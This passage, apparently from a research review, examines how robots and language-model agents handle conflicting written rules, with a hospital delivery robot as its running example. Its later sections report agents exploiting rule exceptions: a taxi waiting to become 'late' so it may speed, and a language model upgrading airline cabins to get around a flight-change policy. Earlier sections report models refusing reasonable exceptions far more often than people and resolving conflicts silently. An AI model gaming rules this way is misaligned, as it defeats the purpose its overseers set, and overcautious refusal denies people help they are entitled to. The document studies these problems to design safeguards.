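Revising the prohibitions in advance covers only the conflicts that people or their software can foresee. Others appear when the agent reaches a situation that nobody described. The staff could then label that situation, and training could continue with corrected costs.

No published study appears to combine written prohibitions, constrained reinforcement learning and people who resolve the conflicts. The closest is Alcaraz's thesis, but the advisers that supervise its learning agent are programs, so no one has tested whether hospital staff could do the same job.

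Asking a person about every conflict would take too long. Alcaraz's taxi agents trained for two million steps each. If 1% of those steps raised a conflict and a person took 30 seconds to settle each one, this would take about 167 hours per agent. The software would have to group similar situations and ask once for each group. State-dependent multipliers, like those of Ma and colleagues, could help find the groups.

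For the hospital, four questions might be enough, one for each combination of urgent or routine medicine and a resting or non-resting ward when the floor is wet. Suppose the staff answer that urgent medicine may always cross the wet floor, and that routine medicine should go through the ward by day and wait at night. The engineer can store these answers as exceptions to R1, R2 and R3 respectively. Every trip then has an option that breaks no rule, so the unavoidable overrun of 0.7 disappears and finite multipliers are enough.

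A stored answer can be misapplied if the recorded description omits a detail that mattered to the person who gave it. A nurse who approved crossing a wet floor to deliver urgent medicine may have pictured an empty corridor. If the software records only "wet floor, urgent medicine", it will apply the same approval to a corridor with a patient on crutches. The hospital should therefore keep the original question with each answer and review both when circumstances change.

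### Robots that stop and ask

A robot can also ask while it is working. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. If a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in a microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which one the person means before acting, because the metal bowl could start a fire.

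The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a score between 0 and 1. Because such scores are often overconfident, the researchers collect examples beforehand, typically 400, in which a person has marked the right option. They use a method called conformal prediction to find a cut-off that the right option's score reaches in a chosen share of these examples, such as 85%. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

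For example, if the cut-off is 0.2 and three options score 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the first two remain and the robot asks the person to choose between them. When new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, the remaining options include the right one at about the chosen rate. This guarantee holds even if the language model is poor, but the robot then asks more often.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. The arm succeeded in 74% of trials with help and 38% without. It asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method based on the model's own probabilities asked for help in every trial and succeeded in 72%. On a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases and raised task success from 51% to 76%.

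These robots gained a lot from asking but asked very often. The tests used language models from 2023, and better ones should leave fewer options in doubt. The results also depend on people answering faithfully, which Ren and colleagues assume. They do not measure what happens when a person who has answered the same question 40 times that day starts approving whichever option is listed first.

KnowNo also addresses doubt about what a person means, as in the microwave example, where the person already has a particular bowl in mind. In the hospital, the robot may understand all three rules, but the nurse may not have decided which should yield. A language model could give route A a score of 0.95 because most hospitals would have the robot cross the floor, and the robot would then go ahead without telling anyone it was breaking a rule. To use KnowNo here, the hospital would need a separate check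 for conflicts between rules. The extra option, "not listed here", would be worth keeping because it lets the nurse choose another solution, such as sending someone with a mop.

### When a question is worth its cost

Whether the robot should ask depends on what a mistake would cost as well as on how unsure it is. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot's best guess matches what the staff would choose, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess, and $c$ the cost of a question. If the staff always answer correctly, the robot should ask when

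$$(1-p)\,L > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose a wrong guess has a loss of 10 and asking a question has a loss of 2. The robot should ask when it is less than 80% confident in its guess, because the expected loss from guessing is then greater than 2. At 70% confidence, for example, the expected loss is 3, so the robot should ask. It should act at 85%, where the expected loss is only 1.5.

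The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table below, a wrong answer from the staff also costs 10, and each minute of waiting adds 0.5 to the cost of a question.

| Circumstances | Effective cost of a question | Ask if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and correct answer | 2 | 80% |
| Prompt answer, wrong one time in ten | 3 | 70% |
| Correct answer after ten minutes | 7 | 30% |
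| Prompt and correct answer, reused on 20 trips | 0.1 per trip | 99% |

With three choices, the robot's confidence in its best guess is always at least one third, so asking would never be worth a ten-minute wait. But if one answer will serve for the next 20 trips, the robot should ask even when it is fairly sure. This supports asking early and asking about general types of situation, provided the later trips are alike.

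Mistakes also differ in seriousness. Suppose the robot is 60% sure that the staff would want it to cross the wet floor and 40% sure that they would want it to wait. If a wrongful crossing has a loss of 10 and needless waiting has a loss of 2, the expected loss is 4 for crossing and 1.2 for waiting. Since asking has a loss of 2, the robot should wait, although it is very unsure what the staff want. KnowNo would have the robot ask if both options reached its cut-off, because it is designed to achieve a fixed success rate and does not weigh one mistake against another.

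The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If the robot reports 85% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, it will act without asking, for an average loss of 3 instead of the loss of 2 from asking. Ren and colleagues' calibration step addresses the same weakness in language models. The hospital would also have to supply $L$ and $c$, which brings back some of the difficulty of choosing weights. Rough values may be enough, because an error in them changes how often the robot asks but still leaves the choice between the rules to the staff.

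### When everyone asks at once

Waiting for an answer can break a rule, as it does under R3. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* describes a similar conflict, in which policies require an AI system both to defer to people and to decide for itself. The hospital therefore has to choose in advance where the robot waits, for how long, and what it does if nobody replies.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of the city and switched off traffic lights at major junctions. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped mid-journey, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

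Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation that they are making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some replies came late enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

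Waymo's own account gives no figures for the number of requests or the length of the delays. The company attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut, but confirms that a safeguard that had worked in smaller power cuts failed to keep up in a large one. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had less experience and far fewer junctions to handle at once.

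Hospital robots could have the same problem. Suppose a supervisor can answer two questions a minute and usually receives one. A burst pipe then wets several corridors, and the robots send six questions a minute. The backlog grows by four a minute, so after 15 minutes 60 questions are waiting and a new one has to wait half an hour. At 0.5 per minute, the penalty for the wait alone is 15, more than the penalty of 10 for a wrong guess. Each question also delays the other robots' questions, which a robot considering only its own delivery would ignore. Meanwhile, the supervisor may have to help with the flood.

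More supervisors would help only if the robots could reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block streets in an earthquake, flood or fire. Supervisors may also have to answer requests in the right order. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have to move one car before another could go, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

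Waymo's main remedy was to tell its whole fleet about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, this gave one general answer in place of thousands of separate ones. The hospital could do the same by telling every robot that, during a flood, urgent medicine goes through the ward and routine medicine waits. This works for emergencies that someone has anticipated. In an unfamiliar emergency, the robot's guesses are less reliable just when answers take longest. KnowNo's guarantee may also fail, because its examples came from ordinary days.

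### Answers prepared by people who disagree

Different people may also give different answers. The day nurse may let the robot through the ward, the night nurse may send it back, and the pharmacist may object to any delay. If the hospital stores all their answers as rules, it has a new set of conflicting rules.

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose an architecture that handles such disagreements without a live conversation. In their view, stakeholders clearly cannot be available in real time for every device, so each supplies norms in advance. The software stores these norms in an avatar for each stakeholder, an idea that Alcaraz later adapted for reinforcement learning. If a hospital's control system detects smoke and every stakeholder's norms call for the fire alarm, the program recommends the alarm.

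If the norms clash, the program tries to resolve the conflict in up to four stages. Liao and colleagues illustrate these stages with a smart speaker that has detected evidence of a serious threat to society.

1. The program considers each stakeholder separately. The law requires legal compliance, the manufacturer wants to collect data without permission, and the user's norms favour privacy, although one of them calls for reporting threats. These positions conflict.
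2. It puts all the arguments together and works out which of them defeat others. Two positions survive. The speaker can collect data and report the threat, or it can protect the user's privacy.
3. It pools the norms themselves, so that a fact from one stakeholder can trigger a norm from another. The manufacturer's norms establish that it does business in Norway, and the law's norms then require it to follow European data protection rules. There are now three positions, so pooling has made the conflict worse.
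4. It applies priority rules that depend on the situation. The law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data, and it outranks the user when there is a threat. One position remains: obey the law, follow the data protection rules and report the threat.

The program can also explain its recommendation by showing which arguments it accepted and what defeated the others. Each stage can greatly increase the number of positions to examine, so for urgent decisions Liao and colleagues suggest starting with the simplest stage and improving the recommendation until a deadline. The hospital could use this as a fallback when a nurse does not reply in time.

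The smart speaker is a worked example, not a trial with real users, and its outcome depends on the priority rules. In the hospital, R1 might come from the safety officer, R2 from the ward and R3 from the pharmacy. A rule that the pharmacy prevails when medicine is urgent would settle the urgent trips. Without a priority for routine trips, the program would have a tie. Liao and colleagues suggest leaving the agent's choices unrestricted as one option for ties. The robot would then follow its reward and take the fastest route, across the wet floor, on every routine trip.

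Liao and colleagues reject majority voting and do not assume a fixed order of stakeholders, since people may not agree on one. They also prevent stakeholders from using their own contested claims to put themselves first. But they assume the priority rules are given and say where the rules come from depends on the field. The pharmacy, the ward and the safety officer would still have to agree on when each gives way.

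## Whether priorities and exceptions can be read from the text

The pharmacy, the ward and the safety officer could avoid that negotiation if a language model could work out from their three sentences which rule to relax. Every method so far needs at least a penalty for relaxing a rule, a weight, a rank or a list of exceptions. "Do not cross wet floors" includes none of these, so people have to supply what is missing unless a model can infer it.

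Some of the missing information can only come from outside the text. A model that puts R3 first because patients need their medicine is relying on what it has learned about hospitals in general, which may not be true of this one. The model also has to detect the conflict. Careful reading can reveal contradictory wording, but the clash between R1, R2 and R3 also depends on the floor plan, and most of the experiments test only reading.

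### Contradictions in the wording

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing tasks built from 100 short requests, such as one for an email asking for a product demonstration. GPT-4o added requirements on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, then wrote further requirements that contradicted them. One email, for example, had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Two annotators corrected the results and a third removed anything unreasonable, which left 864 instructions with one contradiction each and 100 with none.

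The researchers then asked each model whether an instruction contained a contradiction. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of contradictions a model finds with the share of flagged instructions that are actually contradictory. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%. A program that always answered "yes" would score about 66%, so Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 67.1%, showed almost no ability to tell contradictory instructions from sound ones. Claude's scores on the separate types of contradiction imply that it found nearly all of them but also wrongly flagged about 26 of the 100 sound instructions. A hospital could tolerate that rate if it checked its rules once, before training.

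Models were much worse at mentioning the contradictions while doing the task. When the instruction contained one or two contradictions, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned them most often, in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and resolving them itself, with an explanation, in 9%.

An extra prompt telling models to look for contradictions and ask about them changed this, but it also led to unnecessary questions. GPT-4o then asked in 96% of the cases with a contradiction and 40% of those without one. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked in 84% and 22%, respectively. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much each question burdens the staff.

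### Rankings that nobody wrote

A model that proceeds without mentioning a conflict still has to favour one requirement over another. He and colleagues tested whether order affects this choice by placing a new requirement either before or after the one it contradicted, using contradictions in content, keywords and phrases. Models obeyed a requirement more often when it came second.

If models treated prohibitions the same way, the staff could change which rule the robot broke by swapping the order of R1 and R3. Order sometimes carries meaning, since a manager who pins up a new notice may want it to replace an old one. In this experiment, however, the researchers chose the order, so it didn't show what any user wanted.

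Other experiments suggest that the preference for later instructions is not universal. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority in one prompt, such as buyer and seller. Swapping the order of the roles made little difference, but the models still favored one role over the other. With the buyer and seller, 48% of answers followed the buyer's side and dropped the seller's, while 14% did the reverse. Across all eight pairs of roles, 35% of the answers that looked like compromises also leaned one way.

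Lee and colleagues also found the same tendency not to mention a conflict. Models called the two roles incompatible in 72% of direct checks but in only 22% of answers to ordinary tasks. The study tested roles rather than prohibitions, and larger models may behave differently. Still, a hospital that let a language model set its priorities could end up with a fairly consistent ranking based on neither the staff's wishes nor anything in the rules.

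### Impossible or merely difficult

Checking for contradictions requires a clear distinction between rules that nobody can obey together and rules that are only hard to obey. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) needs this distinction because it trains one copy of a model to write instructions and another to follow them, and the writer earns more reward when the follower meets fewer of the requirements. An impossible instruction could therefore earn a high reward, much as an impossible rule drives up a Lagrange multiplier. To prevent this, a third copy of the model filters the instructions, and those it rejects as contradictory or invalid earn no reward.

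The filter's prompt allows it to report a contradiction only if requirements provably exclude each other. For example, text that must be entirely in lowercase cannot have a paragraph beginning with "Agreement", and a single sentence cannot fill three paragraphs. A tight word limit alone does not count as a contradiction. One of the prompt's examples asks for a book review of at most 100 words that covers three plot points and the development of two characters. This is hard, but a very condensed review could do it, so the filter should accept the request. The test, as for rules in a constrained MDP, is whether at least one possible answer meets every requirement.

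On 400 test examples, the filter agreed with human annotators about 79% to 80% of the time. Training without it lowered the follower's scores on three benchmarks by 3.2, 4.1 and 6.0 points, so the filter was useful even though it was imperfect.

However, the filter is prompted to look for a pair of requirements that exclude each other, and to accept the instruction if it cannot identify the requirements at fault. By that criterion it would accept the hospital's three rules even if the prompt included the floor plan, because the robot can always obey any two of them. The hospital would need a filter that also looks for larger sets of conflicting requirements.

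### Clashes that come from the building

A program can establish that three rules clash in a particular building only by showing that no plan obeys all of them. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) tested a related skill, finding a plan when one exists. Its software takes a planning problem, adds constraints that make the shortest solution longer without making the problem impossible, and then translates the problem and constraints into English.

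In one example, an agent has to reach a red ball, which would normally take 4 actions. The constraints require that a green door stay locked, that the agent visit a certain room, and that a purple box be in another room at some point after that visit. With these constraints, the shortest plan takes 14 actions. OpenAI's o3 failed because it tried to pick up the box without facing it. DeepSeek-R1 ignored the constraint about the box.

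Performance fell sharply as the number of constraints increased. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, o3 found a shortest valid plan for 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. The models tested date from 2025 and current ones are considerably stronger, so these figures are probably out of date, but the benchmark can generate harder problems as models improve.

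Every problem in LEXICON has a solution, so the results do not show whether models can recognise an infeasible set of rules. A model's failure to find a plan is also weak evidence that the rules are infeasible, since o3 failed on solvable problems.

The hospital does not need a language model for this step. Mantenoglou and colleagues used a conventional planner to find the shortest solution to each problem, and their software generated and checked problems about ten times faster than the language models solved them. A language model could translate R1, R2 and R3 into logic, and a planner could then test them against the floor plan, much as Lignos and colleagues' program tested a user's sentences against a map. This would detect the conflict reliably if the translation and the map were correct, but it would not show which rule the staff wanted to keep.

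### Exceptions that are written down

It helps to know how well models apply stated exceptions before asking whether they can infer unstated ones, such as the nurse's exception to R2.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify which rules of a written policy a chatbot broke in a conversation with a user. When the rules were independent of each other, GPT-5.5, the best model, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases. This share fell to 35.3% when the policies included exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditional rules, which can make a standard stricter. It fell to 12.9% when the policies also used invented concepts, so that models could not rely on familiar ideas of safety.

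This scoring is severe because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The policies average about 20 rules. A model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 right in 54% of cases. At 95%, it would get them all right in 36%. The added exceptions and conditions may therefore have caused only about two more errors per hundred judgements. Accuracy at that level would be good enough for many purposes, but an agent that trains for millions of steps would encounter many errors.

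### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

Systematic study of unstated exceptions in language models goes back at least to *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which collected people's judgements on 148 short cases about three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and no cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. Of 86 people, 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar go to the front of the queue, but only 5% would allow it for someone whose flight left in three hours.

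The researchers invented the pool rule and varied the reason for it. When the camp banned cannonballs because the noise distracted children in an art class, 70% of people let a child jump in to escape a bee. When the reason was that splashes ruined the artwork, 32% made an exception for a small child who jumped quietly but still made a big splash. Quietness would have been a much better excuse under the first reason. The words "quiet ward" in R2 similarly suggest that the rule is about noise, which would excuse a silent robot. But the nurse may also be worried about infection or patients tripping, neither of which appears in the sentence.

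The models of 2022 could not make these distinctions. InstructGPT had an F1 of 53.9%, compared with 49.4% for random guessing, and almost all its mistakes came from sticking to the rule. Jin and colleagues raised the score to 64.5% by having the model consider the rule's purpose, and who would gain or lose, before it answered. When asked separately whether an action was consistent with the rule's purpose, InstructGPT did worse than chance.

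Newer models still applied rules strictly three years later. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tested 303 people and 13 models on ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and six versions of a possible exception. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has asked the participant not to pay more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. Of the people who saw this version, 92.3% would buy the flour, but most models usually would not. GPT-4o explained that the extra cent could upset the friend.

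People also considered the size of the breach. About 60% would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside a company's delivery area, but only 9% would approve one 15 miles outside. The models' answers depended much less on such differences. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and version, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48.

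Telling models to reason from an ethical theory barely helped, because they produced justifications for refusal under each theory. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average gap between GPT-4o mini's refusal rate and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Further training on people's answers worked better. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points.

| Further training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
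|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues stress the value of explanations, but only the GPT-4o results support this, and Gemini did slightly better with answers alone. In the last row, a model trained on one scenario made more human-like exceptions in the other nine. This matters more for the hospital, because the staff might be able to explain their decisions in a few dozen cases and have a model extend them to new ones. This approach would fall between letting the model work alone and having people write every exception.

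The study is limited for that purpose because each scenario states only one policy, so models never had to choose between two written rules. The participants were also members of the American public, not the people who set the policies. Agreement with the public about flour is weak evidence that a model knows what a particular nurse meant by R2. DiSorbo and colleagues also point out that strictness can be preferable when an exception has legal consequences or affects many people.

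No published replication appears to cover models from 2026. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports a related rigidity, with models refusing to help users get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. But refusing to help someone break a rule is different from deciding whether the rule applies.

### Exceptions in past decisions

Software can look for exceptions in records of what people did instead of guessing them from the sentence. Alcaraz's proposed algorithm, ARIA, starts from a table of past situations and the decision made in each. Every fact in the table, such as "urgency = high", becomes a possible argument. The program begins with a graph containing only an argument for the decision, then searches for a better graph by adding or removing one attack between arguments at a time. It ranks graphs by how many of the decisions they reproduce and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest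 attacks.

With records of porters' trips, the result might be a graph in which "floor = wet" attacks the decision to take route A, and "urgency = high" attacks "floor = wet". Staff could read the graph and delete an exception they did not accept, which would be harder to do with a neural network.

Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on six public datasets. ARIA's accuracy averaged 91.5% and the support vector machine's 89.5%. ARIA's lead comes entirely from one dataset on heart disease, where it reached 79.3% and the support vector machine 57.8%. On the other five, ARIA averaged 93.9% and the support vector machine 95.9%, a small loss of accuracy for a model that people can read.

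The six datasets cover votes in Congress, medical diagnoses, flowers and wine, and none concerns exceptions to rules. The closest test used 200 decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. ARIA reproduced 98.4% of the decisions in the test portion, but Alcaraz gives no result for the standard classifier on those decisions. In one case, ARIA's graph justified sparing two people who were crossing legally instead of five who were not.

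Records show what people did, which may differ from what they thought was allowed. If porters often cross wet floors at the end of a shift because they want to go home, the program could learn "shift = ending" as an exception to R1. The program also cannot learn an exception for a situation that has never occurred, and many unstated exceptions are for rare events like the fallen tree.

### An experiment that could settle the question

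The evidence is strongest for spotting contradictions in wording, which good models do well when asked. There is much weaker evidence that models can detect conflicts that depend on the environment, or tell which rule the people who wrote the rules would give up. Earlier systems that train with one rule per episode can't provide evidence about either ability.

A decisive benchmark would train agents under several written rules, with conflicts known to the designers and rankings supplied by people in advance. It should use the same sentences in different buildings. For example, adding a third, dry corridor to the hospital would make its rules feasible, so a program that read only the sentences would give the same answer with and without the corridor and be wrong in one case. Other buildings should make the rules difficult but possible to obey, to catch false alarms.

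Before any model saw the problem, the rule writers would record which rule should yield in each conflict and what exceptions they would allow. The researchers could then train one group of agents with the writers' priorities, another with priorities inferred by a language model, and a third with random priorities. They should also shuffle the order of the sentences. If the inferred priorities led to about as few violations of the rules the writers wanted kept as the writers' priorities did, people would not need to supply the ranking in settings like these. If the inferred priorities did no better than random ones, the hospital would have to ask its staff for the ranking.

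The benchmark would also have to measure how often people agree with each other. If two nurses on the same ward choose the same rule in only 80% of conflicts, a model that matches one of them 80% of the time does as well as a colleague. Where the nurses disagree, the three sentences may have no single correct ranking.

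## Whether agents turn exceptions into loopholes

Suppose the staff do agree to exempt urgent deliveries from R1. The exception prevents a needless conflict, as long as deliveries become urgent for reasons outside the robot's control. If the robot can make a delivery urgent, training to maximise reward may teach it to do so.

Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, call it norm avoidance when an agent follows the formal rules but gets round their purpose. People do it too. Alcaraz mentions that dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because owners could go out to walk their dogs.

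### The taxi that waited for evening

Alcaraz found the behaviour by accident in Taxi-B, one of the grid worlds for the argument-based judge. A norm forbids speeding, but a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late and may speed. With a passenger, the taxi loses one point per step at legal speed and half a point at high speed. It loses no points for time when it is empty.

The trained taxi waited instead of hurrying to its passenger. It drove fast only in the evening, when it was late enough that the speed limit no longer applied, and the judge recorded no violation.

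The taxi delayed the whole trip to improve its score by only about 3%. The pickup was worth 45 points and the delivery 100, so the taxi's total of 140.5 implies nine fast steps that lost half a point each. At legal speed, those steps would have lost 9 points instead of 4.5. Alcaraz reports no such waiting in Taxi-A, where time before the pickup also loses points.

### What counts as norm avoidance

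A taxi that speeds while an exception applies fails to comply with the speed limit but does not violate it. In Alcaraz's notation, $C$ is −1 if the agent fails to comply with a norm, $D$ is −1 if the norm is defeated, and both are otherwise 0. A violation is then

$$V = \min(0,\; C - D).$$

$V$ is −1 only when the agent fails to comply with a norm that is still in force. For the speeding taxi, $C$ and $D$ are both −1, so $V$ is 0 regardless of how the exception came about.

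Alcaraz's definition treats non-compliance with a defeated norm as avoidance unless the agent meets certain conditions:

- An outside cause defeated the norm, and no path to one of the agent's goals complies with it.
- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

The thesis's wording requires both conditions at once, but they make sense only as alternatives. If both were required, a car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road would be behaving incorrectly, yet Alcaraz counts this as correct.

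During training, the agent learns to predict whether each action will lead to the norm's defeat. The agent is responsible for the defeat if another available action would have made the defeat less likely. Alcaraz defines $C_\dagger$, which counts non-compliance with a norm only if the agent is responsible for that norm's defeat. The program records this responsibility, so the agent cannot escape it by waiting a few steps.

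### Three rankings and six tests

The simplest remedy, Lex, uses lexicographic selection to put this new count below true violations and above reward $R$:

$$V \succ C_\dagger \succ R.$$

This should remove the taxi's reason to wait. If it delays the trip until evening, speeding counts against it, and no gain in reward can make up for that.

Lex still lets the agent use an exception that somebody else created, even when it could easily comply. A longer ranking, Lex-C, addresses this:

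$$V \succ C_\dagger \succ G \succ C \succ R.$$

Here $G$ is the number of goals the agent expects to reach, and $C$ covers all non-compliance, regardless of who defeated the norm. If an obstacle blocks the road, the car may use the pavement to reach its destination, but only if there is no legal detour.

The third version, Lex-O, keeps this order but forgives some of the non-compliance in $C_\dagger$ if the agent had earlier taken the best path to some goal, with as few violations as possible, and could have complied on that path with the norms it defeated.

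Alcaraz tested the rankings on six small problems with predictable outcomes. The problems vary in who defeated the norm, whether a compliant path to the goal exists, and whether a second goal gives the agent another reason to defeat the norm.

| Problem | Who defeats the norm | Compliant path | Second goal | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road | Outside cause | No | No | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
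| Blocked road with a detour | Outside cause | Yes | No | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Buying electricity | Agent | No | No | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Buying electricity after sharing | Agent | No | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Late tram | Agent | Yes | No | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Late tram at a busy stop | Agent | Yes | Yes | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |

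In the electricity problems, an agent may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal amount from a shared local supply. It can deliberately use too little, then buy cheap grid power to store. In the second version of the problem, it uses less because it shares some of the local supply with its neighbours. The tram may speed only when it is late, so it can make itself late by waiting for extra passengers and then speed.

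Lex-O's perfect score depends on a moral judgement. Alcaraz thinks an agent that has shared its electricity should be free to buy more, but notes that anyone who disagrees may prefer Lex-C, which would then be correct in all six problems.

The longer rankings also make every exception a last resort, which suits a blocked road but not a permission that people mean an agent to use freely. In the 2026 Pac-Man experiments of Neufeld and colleagues, deep Q-network agents with permission to eat the blue ghost ate it slightly more often than agents under no norms. This was harmless, since Pac-Man could not change a ghost's colour. Lex-C would stop the agent from eating blue ghosts merely for points. Alcaraz worries about another version of the game, in which Pac-Man may eat an adjacent orange ghost in self-defence, because Pac-Man can make the exception apply by walking up to the ghost.

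### A delivery that becomes urgent by being late

The hospital could create the same loophole by marking any delivery as urgent once it is 20 minutes late. Suppose the floor stays wet and the delay reduces the reward for route A from 10 to 9. The robot can wait 20 minutes and cross without breaking any written rule, because R1 no longer applies, the ward stays quiet, and the medicine arrives.

With the original budgets of 0.1, the best policy is to cross at once on 10% of trips and to wait before crossing on the other 90%. The multipliers settle at 1, 0 and 0. The unavoidable overrun of 0.7 is gone, so an engineer would see feasible rules and stable training. But the robot crosses the wet floor on every trip and delivers most of the medicine late.

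Penalising the delay more heavily would not close this loophole, though it might close the taxi's. The loophole is valuable because the rules conflict. Even with a 50-point penalty for lateness, the robot would still have to wait and then cross on 70% of trips, because every other choice uses up a budget.

Alcaraz's rankings would not close the loophole either. Crossing at once, entering the ward and never delivering all violate a norm in force, whereas waiting and then crossing breaks only a norm that the robot itself has defeated. All three rankings give top priority to avoiding true violations, so they all choose the loophole. The six tests could not reveal this problem because the agent could always comply without norm avoidance, if necessary by giving up its goal, an option that R3 removes.

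The hospital could instead rank avoidance the same as violation. Every choice would then count as one breach, and the reward would favour crossing at once, with the breach on record. In a constrained MDP, adding avoidance to the cost of R1 would bring back the overrun of 0.7. This would be an improvement because the staff could again see that their rules conflict.

Having the pharmacy decide whether medicine is urgent before the robot leaves would be simpler. If the agent must still be able to affect what triggers the exception, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) offers another approach. It trains the agent on an objective that excludes effects passing through a chosen part of the environment, so the agent has no incentive to control that part. The hospital could choose the "urgent" label as that part, so the robot would gain nothing in training by changing it.

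### When creating an exception is legitimate

Sometimes an agent should create an exception. Suppose R2 allows the robot into the quiet ward with a nurse's permission. Asking for permission makes it more likely that R2 will be defeated, so the robot is responsible under Alcaraz's test. If the hospital dropped R3, under Lex the robot would stand still rather than use the permission it had just received.

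Intent might seem a better test than causal responsibility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's reasons for choosing a policy from whether it would benefit from controlling something. A test based on intent would excuse a robot that became late while going round a patient on crutches, even though a quicker route would have kept R1 in force. It would also distinguish people who wanted a dog from people who wanted to go outside.

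But a robot that asks a nurse for permission intends to lift the rule, just like one that deliberately waits until it is late. The two cases differ because the nurse understands the request and can refuse it. A hospital could therefore let the robot trigger exceptions that a person must approve, but prevent it from controlling whether automatic exceptions apply.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for the language model Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests with a simulated airline that forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets all passengers change cabin. The model upgraded customers to a higher cabin, where flight changes were allowed, and then changed their flights. The system card says the policy was designed to prevent this outcome, but the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the manoeuvre "legitimate", while noting that such behaviour could count as gaming the rules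 in other settings.

The benchmark marked the manoeuvre as a failure, so a higher test score cannot explain it. Anthropic attributes it to apparent empathy for customers in difficulty. The behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent every way of changing a flight. This is encouraging for systems that read their rules, but a cost function built only from "do not change the flight" would leave out that purpose.

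Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the same airline policy and considers both readings defensible, because the policy does not specify whether a customer may use the two permissions in sequence. On two tasks that depended on this point, three other models gave the expected answer in 1 of 12 runs on one task and 6 of 12 on the other. A later version of the benchmark permits using the permissions in sequence in one task and forbids it in the other. In a simulated shop, Cao found gaps in the policy, but they affected no tasks because the software rejected the actions that would have exploited them. A ward door that only a nurse can open could provide a similar safeguard in the hospital.

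Models can exploit a loophole even when they understand what the user meant. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with a user who asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, although it always predicted correctly that the user wanted more. Other models, including the Qwen series, usually gave more than one. Because the researchers supplied the conflicting goal, the result shows that some models can exploit an ambiguous instruction, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

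### Gaming budgets, tolerances and costs

The other remedies also leave loopholes. A limit on average cost, for example, allows individual episodes to exceed it. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how bad the worst episodes can be under such a limit. On a simulated navigation task with a budget of 25, one standard algorithm kept its average cost at 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods, so the high-cost episodes more likely came from poor control than from deliberate use of the budget.

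Tolerances and thresholds are easier to exploit. If a tolerance resets at every step, an agent can use it repeatedly. A threshold can let an agent put off its goal forever, as in Tercan and Prabhu's maze.

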